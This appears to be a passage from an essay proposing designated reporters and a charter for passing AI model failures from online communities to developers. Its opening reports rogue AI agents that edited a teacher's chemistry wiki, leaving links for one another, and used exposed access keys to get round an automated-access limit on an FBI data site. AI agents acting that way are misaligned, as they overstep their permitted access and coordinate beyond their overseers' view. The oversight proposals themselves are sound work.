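*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes similar discoveries by other independent researchers. Agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help one another. Kenneth DeGraff found that agents had collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to get data from an FBI crime statistics site. The data was meant for the public, so the agents had got around a limit on automated access rather than broken into a private database.

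Volunteers like these can compare many sites, which a forum's own reporter can't easily do. This lets them recognise a pattern that each site's operator sees only in part.

Swarmchasers began with clues from a published investigation, more than three months after the agents started posting on DseWiki. Searching for known names and phrases is good for finding more of the same activity, but it won't find unrelated failures, such as an app that recommends paracetamol for cats. Volunteers also choose what interests them, and nobody can require them to answer a worried site owner or follow up with a developer. They were still searching in mid-October, when the radio station KASU carried an interview with one of them (*Swarmchaser describes hunting down rogue AI bots* (2026)), but that is too soon to know how long their interest will last.

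A designated reporter could make volunteers' work more useful. If the volunteers at Swarmchasers found suspicious posts on a forum, the forum's reporter could check the server logs, ask the moderators what they had seen and send the evidence to the likely developer. The volunteers would get confirmation, and the developer would get one well-supported report instead of a series of guesses on Discord.

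### How the role can fail

Appointing Ana as the designated reporter can lead other members to stop paying attention. The community should tell them that they may still report directly to a developer, and that Ana relies on their tags. It should also keep a public log of when each tag arrived and whether she has dealt with it. A member who sees that a failure has had no response for a week no longer has a reason to assume Ana has reported it.

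The workload can also become too much for one person, since even curl's team had to stop taking vulnerability reports for a month. Rotation gives reporters time to recover, and pay makes it easier to find replacements. However, unfinished cases can get lost whenever the reporter changes, so the person leaving should go through the open entries with the next one.

Capture is harder to notice. A reporter who gets early access to new models, or hopes to work for a developer, may start treating that developer's failures as minor. Reporters who publish popular models could do the same with failures in their own. Fixed terms and a declaration of interests would help. The log would also let members see whether one company's failures were marked "no action" more often than others'.

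Ana could also miss failures without anybody realising. Suppose she misses 15% of those that members tag. If a deputy checks the same tags and independently misses 15%, only 2.25% are missed by both. But two people with similar knowledge will often make the same mistakes. If two thirds of the failures Ana misses are of kinds that neither of them would recognise, adding the deputy only reduces the share missed from 15% to about 10%. The deputy should therefore know about different things, perhaps security if Ana mostly knows about medical advice.

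A deputy can also assume that Ana has dealt with a tag, which brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. A clear trigger for the deputy to act, such as a tag going three days without a response, makes this less likely.

### A charter for a model-hosting community

Suppose that 40,000 people share and discuss fine-tuned open-weight models on a hosting site. Their charter could contain the following rules.

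1. *People.* One reporter and one deputy serve at a time, for three months each. Their names appear on every discussion page.
2. *What to tag.* Members tag anything that looks like a harmful or seriously wrong output, or unexplained activity by an AI agent. They don't need proof and may tag things they think are probably spam. They can also send a private message.
3. *Looking for failures.* Each week, the reporter reads 50 randomly chosen threads that nobody has tagged and tries a fixed set of questions on the most popular new models.
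4. *Where reports go.* The reporter contacts the person who uploaded the model, and also the original developer if the original model shows the same failure. Urgent cases go to the hosting site's staff on the same day.
5. *Public log.* Every tag gets a number, a date and a status. The log leaves out private conversations, and hides details of vulnerabilities until a fix is available or a disclosure deadline passes.
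6. *Missed deadlines.* The deputy takes over any tag that has had no response after three days. After seven days, it goes to the site's staff.
7. *Direct reports.* Any member may report to a developer without asking the reporter, and can add the report to the log.
8. *Pay and conflicts.* The hosting site pays both people. They declare any work for a model developer, and the deputy handles cases in which the reporter has an interest.
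9. *Testing.* Moderators plant 20 harmless failures a year and publish how many the reporter sent on. Members then vote on whether to keep the arrangement.

If members tag 60 things a week and each takes five minutes to assess, sorting them takes five hours. Writing 15 reports at 20 minutes each takes another five hours, and the weekly search might take two. At $30 an hour, those 12 hours a week would cost about $19,000 a year, not including the deputy's pay. A large hosting site could afford that, but a hobby forum would probably need a grant or a reporter shared with other forums.

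Funding from the site creates its own conflict of interest, because the site may not want attention drawn to failures in models it hosts. The seventh rule lets members bypass a reporter who protects the site.

Twenty planted failures are enough to identify a reporter who misses most of them, but too few to measure performance precisely. If the reporter reports 17 of them, the true reporting rate could be from about 62% to 97%. Moderators should include failures that nobody tags, because a reporter who handles every tag promptly may still miss most failures.
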